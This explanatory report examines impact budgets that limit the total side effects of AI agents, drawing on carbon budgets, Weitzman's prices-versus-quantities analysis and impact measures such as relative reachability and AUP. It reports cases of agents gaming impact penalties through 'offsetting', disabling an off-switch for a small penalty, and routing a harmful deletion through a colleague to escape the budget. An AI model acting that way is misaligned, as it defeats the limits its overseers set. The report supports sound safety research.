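# Impact budgets for autonomous agents: allocating a limited allowance for side effects across time, tasks and agents

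## What an impact budget is

An impact budget is a fixed total of side effects that an AI agent, or a group of agents, may cause over a stated period. An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that pursues a task by using software tools to do things such as run commands, change files or place orders. Each action that disturbs something outside the task uses up part of the budget. When the budget runs out, the agent has to stop, ask a person, or find a way of working that disturbs less. The idea combines research on measuring how much an agent changes its surroundings with climate policy, where governments have spent decades limiting total emissions and dividing the allowance among many parties. Most of what researchers know about impact budgets for agents comes from theory and simulation.

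### Side effects and how to count them

An agent that maintains a company's servers might be allowed to delete files, restart services and send messages to staff and customers. If its task is to free disk space, it should delete old temporary files. But if it also deletes a folder of invoices that an accountant still needs, or restarts the web shop at noon and interrupts forty customers' payments, it has caused side effects, which are changes in the world that its task did not call for. Nobody told the agent to keep the invoices because nobody thought of them. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) attributes side effects to considerations like this one that the designer did not anticipate. A designer can fairly easily list what a task requires, but can't list everything that should stay the same.

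An impact measure avoids the need to list every unwanted side effect. It assigns a number to how much an action or plan changes the world compared with a baseline, which is a reference state or course of events, such as what would happen if the agent did nothing. Lindner and colleagues explain that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a large change that nobody asked for will more often hurt than help. This is a coarse rule, because some large changes are helpful, such as recovering a lost database.

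Choosing the baseline is harder than it looks. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, compare three candidates, and the server agent runs into trouble with all of them:

- **The servers as they were on the agent's first day.** Every update that human staff have installed since then counts as a deviation, which gives the agent a reason to remove it.
- **A world in which the agent never acted.** The agent's own finished work now counts as impact. Having freed the disk and collected the credit, it could lower its score by filling the disk again.
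- **A world in which the agent stops acting now.** Halfway through moving a live database, this point of comparison is itself a disaster, and finishing the job properly counts as a departure from it. Lindner and colleagues give the case of a car on a highway, where doing nothing probably means a crash.

A usable measure also has to ignore nearly everything that happens, because any action rearranges an enormous number of atoms. Naiff and Goel repeat a thought experiment in which an AI works out that its actions have nudged the Earth very slightly, so that in a billion years the planets will follow different orbits. If impact were measured by displaced mass, killing every human being would be trivial by comparison. The measure therefore has to be based on what people care about. On a server, ten thousand new lines in a log file might count for nothing and one lost invoice for a good deal.

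How hard a change is to reverse also matters. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of agents whose instructions change while they are working, sorts actions into four classes. Some change nothing, such as reading a log. Some can be reversed exactly, such as moving a file to another folder. Others can be only partly repaired, such as sending customers a mistaken message, which the company can follow with a correction and an apology. The rest cannot be repaired at all, such as deleting the only copy of a file. Once the agent has acted, a better model or plan cannot make the action easier to reverse, which is a good reason to count impact before an action rather than after.

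Once impact can be measured, it can be deducted from a budget. The charge is the amount deducted for one action, and the account is the running record of charges and remaining budget. If the company allows 100 units of impact for the month and the noon restart has a charge of 3, the account records that charge and the 97 units left.

Much of the earlier research on impact measures set no limit on total impact. In the scheme that Lindner and colleagues analyse, the designer subtracts a multiple of the measured impact from the reward that the agent learns to maximise. Each unit of impact therefore reduces the reward by the same amount, and nothing limits how often an agent with a valuable enough task will accept that penalty. A budget instead fixes the total impact allowed, so the value of each unit depends on how many are left and what the agent could still do with them.

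### Why limits on single actions are not enough

The obvious safeguard is to check actions one at a time. For example, the server agent might be allowed to restart one service and delete at most 100 files per command. Such limits are mostly enough for an agent that works for ten minutes while someone watches.

Agents now work for much longer and in much larger teams. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 concurrent agents solved a famous problem in the mathematics of fluids about 88 hours after the first agents were launched. Staff gave the agents new prompts along the way, and the agents worked in isolation on pure mathematics, so the case is evidence of scale and not of harm. The 88 hours are elapsed time, unlike the "time horizon" that the evaluation group METR publishes for AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier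 AI Models* explains that a time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds with a given probability, and that it does not measure how long an agent can act alone.

At one restart every ten minutes, the server agent would make 528 restarts in 88 hours. If each interrupts the shop for a minute, customers lose almost nine hours of service, even though no single restart breaks a rule. The limit on deletions fails in the same way, because an agent can remove 5,000 files by issuing fifty commands that each stay within the limit.

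With several agents, actions that are harmless on their own can do damage together. Suppose the shop runs on three machines, and any one can restart without customers noticing. Three agents see the same alert about slow pages. Each restarts a different machine, as its rules allow, and the shop goes down. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) simulates fifty purchasing agents that respond to a similar shared trigger. Together they exceed their owner's limit on losses, although every purchase passes its own check.

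Stricter limits on each agent would not solve this. If the company can bear 100 restarts a month and runs 10,000 agents, an equal share is one hundredth of a restart each, which is too little for any agent to do work that requires one. The company has to limit the total number of restarts instead, and it needs some way to decide which agents get to use them.

### Permissions, spending caps and impact budgets

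An impact budget is easy to confuse with permissions and spending caps, which companies already use. A permission determines whether an agent may do something, and it is not used up by being exercised. An agent with permission to delete files in a folder may delete the thousandth file just as it may delete the first. A spending cap limits what the agent consumes, usually money, computing time or tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes, and for which its provider charges).

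Some invented figures for the server agent show how far these can come apart.

| Action | Permission | Cost of running the model | Charge against the impact budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read three months of logs to find a fault | yes | $40 | 0 units |
| Restart the web shop at noon | yes | $0.05 | 3 units |
| Delete old backups that have no second copy | yes | $0.02 | 20 units |
| Erase the customer database | no | – | – |

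The most expensive action is harmless, and the most harmful permitted action costs two cents. A spending cap would therefore stop the agent that reads logs long before it stopped the agent that deletes backups. A budget cannot replace permissions, because the company would not want an agent to take some actions, such as the one in the last row, no matter how much of its budget remained.

Current products commonly cap resource use. *Budget*, a documentation page for Docker's agent tool, describes ceilings on dollars, tokens and working time. AWS's guidance *Adopt specification-driven tasks for frontier agents and long-running workflows* recommends limits on duration, tokens and memory. Neither sets a numerical limit on an agent's effects on the world, but the engineers behind these caps have already run into several problems that will also arise with impact budgets.

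Docker's tool for limiting spending makes agents that use the same named budget share one allowance. If each agent had its own, a run could spend the maximum many times over by starting more agents. AWS likewise advises that an agent should pass its remaining budget on to any subagent it starts to do part of its task. Docker's tool checks the limits between turns, so a run can go over by whatever the current turn costs. That is a few cents when the budget is for money, but under an impact budget the current turn might be the one that deletes the backups. Docker's tool also adds nothing to its dollar count for a model with no listed price, though it does display a warning. An impact budget that counted unfamiliar actions as zero would put no limit on actions whose harm nobody yet knows.

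### Carbon budgets and cap-and-trade

A carbon budget is the total amount of carbon dioxide that humanity can emit while keeping global warming below some limit. Scientists can calculate one because the warming that carbon dioxide causes is nearly proportional to all the carbon dioxide people have ever emitted, and depends rather little on when or where they emitted it. They work out the total that corresponds to a warming limit, then subtract past emissions to get the remaining carbon budget, which is the amount the world can still emit with a stated chance of staying below the limit. The idea carries over to agents only if harm also depends mainly on a total. Some harm plausibly does, such as lost files or customers' lost patience. But the three restarts that brought down the shop did more damage together than they would have done on three different days, and no one has established for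 agents the kind of proportionality that climate scientists have measured. Naiff and Goel find it hard even to define low impact formally.

Cap-and-trade is a way to limit the total emissions of many companies. A government caps the emissions of, for example, all power stations and steelworks in a year. It gives away or auctions allowances up to the cap, each permitting one tonne of emissions. At the end of the year, each company must hand back one allowance for every tonne it emitted, and it pays a penalty if it has too few. Until then, companies may trade allowances. Suppose one plant can cut a tonne of emissions for €20, another can do so for €80, and an allowance costs €50. The first plant cuts an extra tonne and sells its spare allowance to the second. Each is €30 better off, total emissions are the same, and the government did not need to know either plant's costs. The European Union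 has run such a system since 2005. It depends on reliable measurement of each plant's emissions and on the fact that a tonne does the same damage to the climate wherever it is emitted. Neither condition holds automatically for agents. A unit of disruption in a web shop and a unit in a payroll system are equal only if the impact measure makes them so, and how well any measure can do that is an open question.

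### A budget of 100 units

The rest of this report uses one small example. The company allows 100 units of impact for one month, and its agents have two tasks. Task A is moving the company's files to a new storage system, and Task B is closing old user accounts. Both cause some side effects, such as broken links and people locked out of things they still use. The agents could avoid more of these side effects by working more slowly or skipping the awkward cases, so they can finish more work if they are allowed more impact.

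An extra unit of impact is worth 10 − 0.1*x* to task A and 6 − 0.1*x* to task B, where *x* is the impact that task has already used. The value of an extra unit falls as *x* grows because the agents do the most useful steps first. For task A, an extra unit is worth about 10 at first, 8 after 20 units, and nothing after 100. For task B, it is worth about 6 at first and nothing after 60. If impact can be divided into arbitrarily small amounts, the total value of using *x* units is 10*x* − 0.05*x*² for task A and 6*x* − 0.05*x*² for task B, so 20 units would bring 180 for task A and 100 for task B.

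Left to themselves, the two tasks would use 160 units between them. The budget is 100, so somebody has to go without something.

The example assumes that the company knows both formulas in advance, that the two tasks don't interfere with each other, and that a unit of impact does the same harm wherever it occurs. It also takes the total of 100 as given. Anyone designing a real budget must first decide how large the total should be and who has the authority to set it. They must then decide what to charge for each action, including whether a restart is 3 units or 30, and whether repairing a mistake earns any units back. They must also decide when agents may spend the budget, since spending 100 units in one night is different from spending three or four a day, and who may spend it when two tasks, or two thousand agents, have a claim on it. Finally, they must work out which effects the budget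 fails to count. If the server agent asks a colleague in another department to delete the invoices, the invoices are still lost, but the account stays at 97.

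## Setting the size of the total

The company in the running example allows 100 units of impact a month, but nothing so far explains why the total should be 100 rather than 50 or 500. Climate scientists derive their total by working backwards from a warming limit, and a company could do something similar for harm that its agents cause gradually. Preventing an agent from carrying out a single disastrous plan requires a different calculation, and for some kinds of harm a price per unit works better than a fixed total.

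### Working backwards from a limit

In the Paris Agreement, governments undertook to try to limit global warming to 1.5 °C above its pre-industrial level. That limit is a political choice, which scientists then convert into tonnes of carbon dioxide. Rogelj, Forster and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating and tracking the remaining carbon budget for stringent climate targets*, give the formula:

remaining budget = (warming limit − warming so far − future warming from other causes − warming still to come after emissions stop) ÷ warming per tonne − Earth-system feedbacks

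*Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) gives values for these terms. Warming so far includes only the part that people caused, which averaged 1.24 °C over 2016–2025. The other causes, which include methane and aerosols (fine particles that reflect sunlight and so offset part of the warming), will probably add 0.10 °C. Some warming may also occur after emissions stop, because the climate responds with a lag, but the central calculation in effect sets this term to zero. That leaves 0.16 °C.

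A thousand billion tonnes of carbon dioxide warm the planet by about 0.45 °C, so 0.16 °C corresponds to roughly 360 billion tonnes. The scientists subtract 213 billion tonnes for emissions in the second half of the decade, because the 1.24 °C average describes the middle of it. They subtract another 7 billion for feedbacks that the other terms leave out, such as thawing permafrost. These rounded inputs give a little under 140 billion tonnes, and the published figure is 130 billion from the start of 2026. At the 2025 rate of emissions, that would last a little more than three years.

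The 130 billion tonnes give only an even chance of staying below 1.5 °C. Anyone who wants better odds has to accept a smaller total, as the estimates by Forster and colleagues show:

| Chance of staying below 1.5 °C | Remaining budget from the start of 2026 (billion tonnes of CO2) |
|---|---|
| 17% | 340 |
| 33% | 210 |
| 50% | 130 |
| 67% | 80 |
| 83% | 30 |

These odds reflect only the uncertainty about how much warming each tonne causes. The budget could also move by about 200 billion tonnes in either direction, more than the central estimate, depending on how far countries cut methane and other pollutants. Rogelj and colleagues report that defining warming with different ways of averaging the world's temperature can change the budget by more than 400 billion tonnes.

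A company could use the same calculation for its agents if it could estimate each term. Suppose it is the start of December, and the company wants to lose no more than 400 customers to disruption this year. So far 100 have left. Mistakes by human staff will drive away another 80 before the year ends, and 10 more will leave when they notice mistakes that agents have already made. That leaves 210. If each unit of impact drives away 2 customers, the agents can use 105 units. The company subtracts 5 units for knock-on effects, such as departing customers warning their friends, which leaves a budget of 100.

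The 2 is the hard number to estimate. If the company thinks it could be anything from 1 to 3, the total could be anything from 205 units down to 65, and a cautious company would choose 65. Climate scientists estimated their equivalent from temperature records and many models, and Rogelj and colleagues report that it holds up to at least 7,300 billion tonnes of total emissions. Agents have no comparable figure, so an operator's total is a guess until it has one, though the formula shows which quantity the operator is guessing.

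### Emitted or re-estimated

In its last major assessment, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate research, estimated that people could emit 500 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the start of 2020 and still have an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5 °C. Six years later, the remaining budget was 130 billion tonnes. According to Forster and colleagues, emissions accounted for about 250 billion tonnes of the 370 billion tonne fall, and revisions to scientists' estimates accounted for the rest, about a third.

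The largest revision, for aerosols, cut the carbon budget by around 100 billion tonnes. These particles cool the planet more in newer models than in older ones, so more warming will appear as countries clean up their air. An updated estimate of warming so far cut the budget by a few tens of billions of tonnes, and a newer set of emission scenarios cut it by about 10 billion.

Revisions can also increase a budget. In June 2025 the University of Leeds' *Scientists find three years left of remaining carbon budget for 1.5°C* put the remaining budget at 130 billion tonnes from the start of that year. People then emitted about 42 billion tonnes, but a year later the estimate was still 130 billion. Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory*, which presents the same data, explains that estimated warming had risen less than expected, which largely offset a year of emissions.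 In November 2026 the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* put the budget at 150 billion tonnes, although that year's emissions were projected to reach 43.3 billion.

Agents' budgets will need the same kind of correction. Suppose the server agents have used 40 of their 100 units when the company discovers that broken links annoy customers more than it had thought, and it lowers the month's total to 80. The agents now have 40 units left, because they used 40 and the company removed 20. An account that recorded only the balance would make it look as if the agents had been careless. It should list charges and revisions separately, along with who made each revision and on what evidence. Otherwise a manager who wants more work done can always find a reason to raise the total when agents run short, and the budget will no longer limit their side effects.

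### Harm that adds up and harm that comes in bursts

Capping a running total makes sense only where harm depends on the sum of what everyone has done, as is nearly true of carbon dioxide emissions. Budget designers need to check whether this holds for each type of side effect an agent can have.

Lost data mostly adds up. If agents destroy ten unique files in March and ten more in May, the loss is the same as if they had destroyed all twenty in one night. Copies complicate this slightly because a file is lost only when its last copy is deleted, so the amount a deletion counts against the budget would have to depend on how many copies remain.

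Losses of trust are harder to add up. Each mistaken message uses up some of customers' patience, so twenty mistakes do more damage than one. But customers also forgive and forget, so a mistake from last year matters less than one from last week. Methane is somewhat similar because it breaks down in the atmosphere within about a decade, and climate scientists leave it out of the carbon total and estimate its warming separately. A budget for trust should probably refill slowly as customers forget old mistakes.

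Overload depends on how fast the agents act, not on the total number of actions. Suppose a database can answer 50 queries a second. If agents spread 86,400 queries evenly over a day, they send one a second, which the database can easily handle. If they send the same number within ten minutes, they send 144 a second, and the database stops responding to anyone. To prevent this with a daily total alone, the company would have to allow only 50 queries a day, because the agents might send them all in the same second. It needs to limit the rate instead.

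The harm from a side effect can depend on where and when it happens. An hour's interruption to the payroll system is a nuisance in the middle of the month but a serious problem on payday. The company can deduct more from the impact budget for an interruption on payday, as long as whoever sets the deductions knows when payday is.

| Effect | What the harm mainly depends on | Suitable limit |
|---|---|---|
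| Deleting files that have no other copy | how many are lost, and their value | a total |
| Sending customers mistaken messages | how many, with old ones counting less | a total that slowly refills |
| Querying a shared database | how many per second | a rate limit |
| Restarting machines that back each other up | how many are down at once | a limit on simultaneous restarts |
| Publishing a confidential file | whether it happens even once | a prohibition |

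The table rests on reasoning about each case, since nobody has measured these relationships for working agents. An operator could start measuring them with its own records. A total is probably a good limit for whatever causes complaints if monthly complaints rise roughly in line with the month's charges, and if months with the same total but very different timing bring similar numbers of complaints. It isn't a good limit if one frantic night produces more complaints than a busy month.

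### An allowance that stops short of catastrophe

The climate method assumes that harm comes in many small pieces. Some researchers worry more about an agent choosing one terrible plan because it scores well on the task. To prevent this, the allowance should be large enough for a reasonable plan but too small for a catastrophic one. In *How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?*, AI safety researcher Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout (2020), works out when such an allowance exists and how to find it.

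The analysis gives each plan a utility *u*, which is its score on the task, and an impact *I*. The allowance *R* can act as a cap or set the size of a penalty. With a cap, the agent picks the plan with the highest *u* among those with *I* ≤ *R*. With a penalty, it picks the plan with the highest *u* − *I*/*R*, so each unit of impact subtracts 1/*R*, and a larger *R* makes the penalty smaller.

Some hypothetical plans for moving the company's files show the difference. The score measures how fast the files arrive, and files lost on the way don't affect it.

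| Plan | *u* | *I* | Chosen under a cap when *R* is | Chosen under a price when *R* is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | below 10 | below 20 |
| Move files slowly and check every link | 0.5 | 10 | 10 to 18 | 20 to 50 |
| Check only the links in shared folders | 0.55 | 18 | 18 to 20 | never |
| Move files fast and repair links afterwards | 0.7 | 20 | 20 to 200 | 50 to 600 |
| Wipe the old system along the way, with no backup | 1 | 200 | 200 or more | above 600 |

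Under an impact penalty, the agent chooses a higher-utility plan over another once *R* exceeds the plan's extra impact divided by its extra utility. The fast move has 10 more units of impact and 0.2 more utility than the slow one, so the agent prefers it once *R* exceeds 50. The agent never chooses the partial check, which adds too much impact for its small gain in utility. TurnTrout proves that every plan an agent would choose under some penalty is also one it would choose under some cap, but that the reverse doesn't hold.

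Good alternatives also make an agent less likely to choose the disastrous plan. If wiping the old system were the only way to move the files, an agent facing a price would do it once *R* passed 200. With the fast move available, wiping adds only 0.3 to the score for 180 more units of impact, so the agent doesn't choose it until *R* passes 600. This is partly why TurnTrout concentrates on prices, which tend to leave a wider gap between the values of *R* that allow reasonable plans and those that allow catastrophes.

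In practice nobody can list every plan. TurnTrout's main theorem needs only four numbers: the lowest and highest scores of reasonable plans, the most impact a reasonable plan has, and the least impact a catastrophe has. Suppose that scores run from 0 to 1, reasonable plans score between 0.4 and 0.7 and have an impact of at most 10, and catastrophes have an impact of at least 100. Then the proof goes roughly like this:

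1. The best reasonable plan scores at least 0.3 more than any plan that scores below 0.4, and has at most 10 more units of impact. By *R* = 10/0.3, or about 33, it therefore beats all of those inadequate plans.
2. A catastrophe can score at most 1 more than doing nothing, and has at least 100 more units of impact. It can't win before *R* = 100, which is three times as high.
3. A catastrophe also has to beat the reasonable plans. It scores at most 0.6 more than the worst of them and has at least 90 more units of impact, so it can't win before *R* = 150. That is 4.5 times as high as 33.

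The theorem calls a range of allowances α-buffered if catastrophes can first win at an *R* at least 1 + α times the one by which a reasonable plan has won. When scores run from 0 to 1, the simpler version, which leaves out the third step, guarantees this if

(least impact of a catastrophe ÷ most impact of a reasonable plan) × (highest reasonable score − lowest reasonable score) ≥ 1 + α

If catastrophes have ten times the impact and reasonable scores have a spread of 0.3, the left side is 3 and the buffer is 2. TurnTrout gives the improved buffer as 4.5, although by the post's definition a ratio of 4.5 gives a buffer of 3.5. Either buffer leaves plenty of room.

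The buffer is only a ratio, so the company can't use it to choose a starting value for *R*. If the units are large, an *R* of 1 might already allow a catastrophe. TurnTrout therefore advises starting from a tiny, familiar impact, such as that of making one paperclip, and raising *R* in steps of that size until the agent does acceptable work. The server company could start from the measured impact of restarting a test machine that nobody uses. With a ratio of 4.5, it could double *R* each time without skipping the safe range, provided the first value was low enough.

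These results are mathematical and assume an agent that reliably picks the best plan by the given formula. TurnTrout reports no experiments testing them. They also require an impact measure that scores catastrophes far above ordinary work. TurnTrout accepts that people will have to argue informally that this gap exists, and Naiff and Goel's difficulties in defining low impact suggest that the argument won't be easy.

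The theorem concerns a single choice of plan, whereas a monthly budget covers many. Suppose a reasonable job uses 3 units and a catastrophe uses 60. An allowance of 6 units per job is enough for the job and far too small for the catastrophe. But a company that runs a thousand such jobs a month needs a total of 3,000 units, which is also enough for fifty catastrophes. The more work a budget covers, the less its total does to prevent any single disaster, so a large budget needs a separate limit on each plan.

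In the comments on the post, Donald Hobson objects to penalizing impact instead of capping it. Hobson writes that a penalty would allow a plan with an impact of 10⁵⁰ and a utility of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, which probably involves taking over the universe, whereas a cap would stop it. TurnTrout replies that utility in this setting can't exceed 1 and that the theorem's conditions are enough to keep the agent safe. TurnTrout also mentions theoretical reasons against caps, without giving them, but concedes that the buffer for a cap is simpler because it only requires comparing the plans' impacts.

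For a single plan, the reply works. If utility can't exceed 1 and doing nothing has no impact, a fixed penalty per unit of impact implicitly caps the plan's impact at *R*, because above that the penalty would exceed 1 and the plan could gain at most 1. Over a month of work, though, Hobson's worry still applies in a milder form. A thousand plans can each stay below *R* while their total impact reaches nearly a thousand times *R*, and a constant penalty rate doesn't prevent this. Operators also tend to value tasks in money, which has no natural maximum.

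### When a cap beats a price

Economists had compared caps and prices long before anyone applied them to AI. Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), considers a planner who wants cleaner air and doesn't know exactly what it will cost the polluter to clean up. The planner can order a fixed amount of cleaning, or pay a fixed price for each unit and let the polluter decide how much to do. If the planner knew all the costs and benefits, the two would give the same result. Since the planner doesn't, one of them usually does better. The expected advantage of the price is

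Δ = σ²*B*″/(2*C*″²) + σ²/(2*C*″)

Here σ² is the average squared error in the planner's estimate of marginal cost, the cost of one more unit of cleaning. *C*″ is how fast marginal cost rises as the polluter cleans more. *B*″ is how fast the benefit of one more unit changes, and it is negative because each extra unit helps less as the air gets cleaner. A price works better than a cap when Δ is positive, which happens when *C*″ is larger than the absolute value of *B*″, and a cap works better when it is smaller.

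For agents, the good produced is avoided impact, which prevents harm but requires giving up some task value. A cap therefore does better when, as total impact rises, the harm from an extra unit grows faster than the task value of an extra unit falls.

Task A from the running example illustrates this. The company believes that an extra unit is worth 10 − 0.1*x* to the task, but the true value is equally likely to be 1 higher or 1 lower at every *x*. The agents know which, but the company has to set its rule before it finds out. It can cap impact at 50 units or charge 5 per unit, in which case the agents use 60 units if the value is high and 40 if it is low. The table gives the average loss compared with what the company would have chosen had it known the true value.

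| Harm from one more unit | Loss with a cap of 50 | Loss with a price of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Always 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 5 at the 50th unit, rising by 0.3 with each further unit | 1.25 | 11.25 |

In the first row, each unit does the same harm, so the price can reflect that harm exactly, while the cap stops useful work or permits wasteful work. In the second row, the staff who deal with complaints might be close to their limit, so that each new problem takes longer to fix than the last. Ten units too many would then do a lot of damage, which the cap prevents. Weitzman's formula gives the same differences, 5 in favour of the price in the first row and 10 in favour of the cap in the second.

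This result is in tension with the carbon method, which needs a roughly constant effect per unit. If each unit of an agent's impact drives away 2 customers and each lost customer costs the company the same amount, the harm per unit is constant and a price works better than a fixed total. A fixed total is worth having only if the harm rises sharply at some point. For example, the company might break the terms of its bank loan once it loses 400 customers. The same distinction between effect and harm applies to the climate, where warming can rise in proportion to emissions while the damage from warming rises faster. An operator who wants a fixed total should be able to say what would go wrong if the agent slightly exceeded it.

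Weitzman gives several cases in which a small change does make things much worse, such as a river that becomes just too dirty to swim in, or a rescue operation that needs a certain number of flights. Offering airlines a price per flight might bring too few planes, which would be a disaster. He also notes that prices can fail very badly in more situations than caps can. If each extra unit of cleaning costs barely more than the last, a small mistake in the price hugely changes what the polluter does. In the example, if the value of an extra unit to task A fell by only 0.01 per unit instead of 0.1, a price that was too low by 1 would release 100 extra units instead of 10. Agents with a long queue of similar jobs, all worth about the same, might be in this position.

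A footnote in *Prices vs. Quantities* adds that, with some patterns of costs, no price will produce certain amounts. Likewise, a company can get the partial link check with a cap of 18 units but not with any price.

Prices become more attractive when there are many producers whose costs vary independently, because each can respond to its own circumstances and the errors in the total partly cancel out. Weitzman also shows that this advantage disappears if all the producers' costs move together, since the group then behaves like one big producer. Having many agents is therefore a reason to use prices only if their errors are largely independent. Ten thousand agents that run on the same model and read the same alert may well all misjudge the value of a restart in the same direction. Nobody has measured how closely the errors of such agents agree, though this would affect which rule their owner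 should use.

The basic rule also seems to hold when several authorities act separately. Weitzman (2019), in *Prices versus quantities across jurisdictions*, finds that when jurisdictions pollute one another, each should still choose between prices and quantities by comparing the slopes of its own costs and benefits, provided that the uncertainties in different jurisdictions are independent. Companies whose agents disturb one another's systems are in a similar situation, but the result would apply to them only if they could quantify the harm.

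All of these comparisons assume that a rule stays fixed for a while once it is set. Weitzman notes that if planners could correct a price continually and producers responded at once, the curvature of costs and benefits would no longer determine which kind of rule is better. A company can change the price it charges its agents within seconds, much faster than a government can change a tax, and some training methods adjust such a price automatically. This helps with overloaded servers, which a monitor shows immediately, but much less with a deleted invoice that the accountant doesn't look for until the end of the tax year.

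## Measuring how much each action uses up

In the running example, restarting the web shop at noon uses 3 units of the impact budget and deleting the only backups uses 20. Those numbers are invented, and a real budget needs a rule for calculating them before the agent acts. The rule also has to measure unlike effects, such as a lost invoice and a slow website, on the same scale, unless the company keeps a separate budget for each kind. And equal totals have to represent about equal harm, so that twenty actions using 3 units each are about as harmful as three actions using 20 each.

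Researchers designed the best-known impact measures as training penalties and tested them mostly in gridworlds, small simulated boards where an agent moves one square at a time. These measures meet some of the requirements for tracking a budget, but their values are hard to add up across actions.

### Counting lost options

One way to measure a change is to count the options it removes. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, do this by checking which states of the world the agent could still bring about. The reachability *R*(*x*; *y*) of state *y* from state *x* is the expected value of γ^*N*, where *N* is the number of steps the agent needs by the best route and γ is a number up to 1. If γ is below 1, states that take longer to reach count for less. If γ is exactly 1, *R* is the agent's best chance of ever getting there.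 Relative reachability is then

impact = average over all states *s* of max(*R*(baseline; *s*) − *R*(current; *s*), 0)

A simpler measure depends only on whether the agent could return to the baseline. It gives every irreversible action the maximum score of 1, so breaking a hundred vases scores no higher than breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues tested both measures in a gridworld where a box blocks the agent's way. The agent can take a short route by pushing the box permanently into a corner, or a slightly longer one by pushing it aside. It can't restore the exact starting position after either. Agents with the simpler measure pushed the box into the corner whichever baseline they used. Agents with relative reachability took the longer route, because a box in the corner makes more states unreachable.

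Attainable utility preservation (AUP) counts goals instead of states. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which it doesn't pursue but which stand in for things that someone might want later. The charge for action *a* in state *s* is

charge = Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, do nothing)| ÷ Σ *Q*ᵢ(*s*, do nothing)

where both sums run over the auxiliary goals and *Q*ᵢ is the most reward the agent could still collect for goal *i* after that action. The goals need not resemble what people actually want. Turner and colleagues generated them at random and found that five were enough to produce cautious behaviour, presumably because something like a broken machine gets in the way of most goals at once.

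A small case shows what happens when an account adds these charges up. The server holds four invoices with no copies, and the agent deletes them one at a time. For AUP, let there be four auxiliary goals, each worth 1 if the agent can still open a particular invoice and 0 if it can't. The first deletion changes one of them, so the charge is

(|0 − 1| + |1 − 1| + |1 − 1| + |1 − 1|) ÷ (1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 0.25

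The server has 2⁴ = 16 possible states, because each of the four invoices is either there or gone. Under relative reachability with γ = 1, deleting one invoice rules out the 8 states that contain it, so the charge is 8 ÷ 16 = 0.5. The table shows the rest of the calculation, in which each deletion is compared with doing nothing at that moment.

| Deletion | Relative reachability | AUP | AUP with a fixed divisor |
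|---|---|---|---|
| First invoice | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Second invoice | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Third invoice | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Fourth invoice | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Total | 0.94 | 2.08 | 1.00 |

The four invoices are equally valuable, but relative reachability counts each deletion half as much as the one before. In a large archive, an agent that had already deleted ten files could delete all the others for less than 0.001 in total. AUP makes the opposite error and counts later deletions more, because its divisor shrinks as options disappear. Neither error matters much when the penalty only has to keep an agent from breaking one vase, but both would make a monthly budget unusable. The company can fix AUP by calculating the divisor once, at the start of the month. Turner and colleagues also allow scaling by the penalty for some mild action, so one restart of a test machine could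 serve as the unit. For relative reachability, Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states that people value. Suitable weights would make the four deletions count equally, but somebody would have to choose them.

Relative reachability counts only lost options, whereas AUP counts any change in what the agent can achieve. Turner and colleagues chose to count gains because an agent that blocks its own shutdown gains options, and a measure that counts only losses would record no impact. The drawback for a budget is that saving a database from a failing disk at the last moment uses up as much of the allowance as destroying it.

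Calculating either measure in advance is hard. Calculating relative reachability exactly means comparing every pair of states, which Krakovna and colleagues consider impractical beyond gridworlds. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) later proposed a related measure, but its exact calculation ran out of memory in a puzzle with three boxes and three coins. An approximate version still left about one side effect per game, compared with three for an agent without any measure. AUP needs only one learned function per goal, and Lindner and colleagues mention later work that applied it in more complex but still simulated environments.

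### What the baseline does to a running total

Both measures need a baseline, and each of the three baselines introduced earlier causes some errors in the recorded impact. The following examples show how a measure that counts any difference from the baseline would score three events on the company's servers.

| Event | Baseline: the starting state | Baseline: the agent never acted | Baseline: the agent does nothing at this step |
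|---|---|---|---|
| Staff retire an old service, a change of 10 units | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| The agent saves a database worth 5 units from a failing disk, as its task requires | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| The agent schedules a job that will erase 4 units' worth of logs next week | 4, next week | 4, next week | 0 |

When the baseline is the starting state, other people's changes use up the agent's allowance unless the agent prevents them. Krakovna and colleagues (2018) built a gridworld in which a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry diner and the agent's task is to reach a square elsewhere. Eating the sushi is an irreversible change, so agents that used relative reachability or AUP with this baseline took the dish off the belt before the diner could eat it.

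If the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted, the saved database counts as a difference every day it survives. At 5 units a day, the rescue uses up the budget of 100 in twenty days, unless the agent lets the database fail after all. Researchers call this kind of undoing "offsetting". In another of the gridworlds, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. With this baseline, several versions of the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. An account could deduct the 5 units only once, when the difference first appears. But if it refunded them when the difference disappeared, the agent would still gain by destroying the database.

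The remaining baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that step. It counts each action against the budget once, when the agent takes it, so undoing the action later restores none of the budget. This baseline can miss delayed harm. If the agent schedules a deletion for next week, nothing changes today, and by next week the deletion would happen even if the agent did nothing, so it is never counted.

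Turner and colleagues use an example to calculate how large this error can be. A system shuts the agent down unless the agent disables the off-switch within two steps, and the single auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on. Disabling the switch at the first step gets a penalty of only 1 before scaling, because an agent that does nothing at that step can still disable the switch at the next. If the penalty were measured against being off, it would be 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 for the γ of 0.996 used in the experiments.

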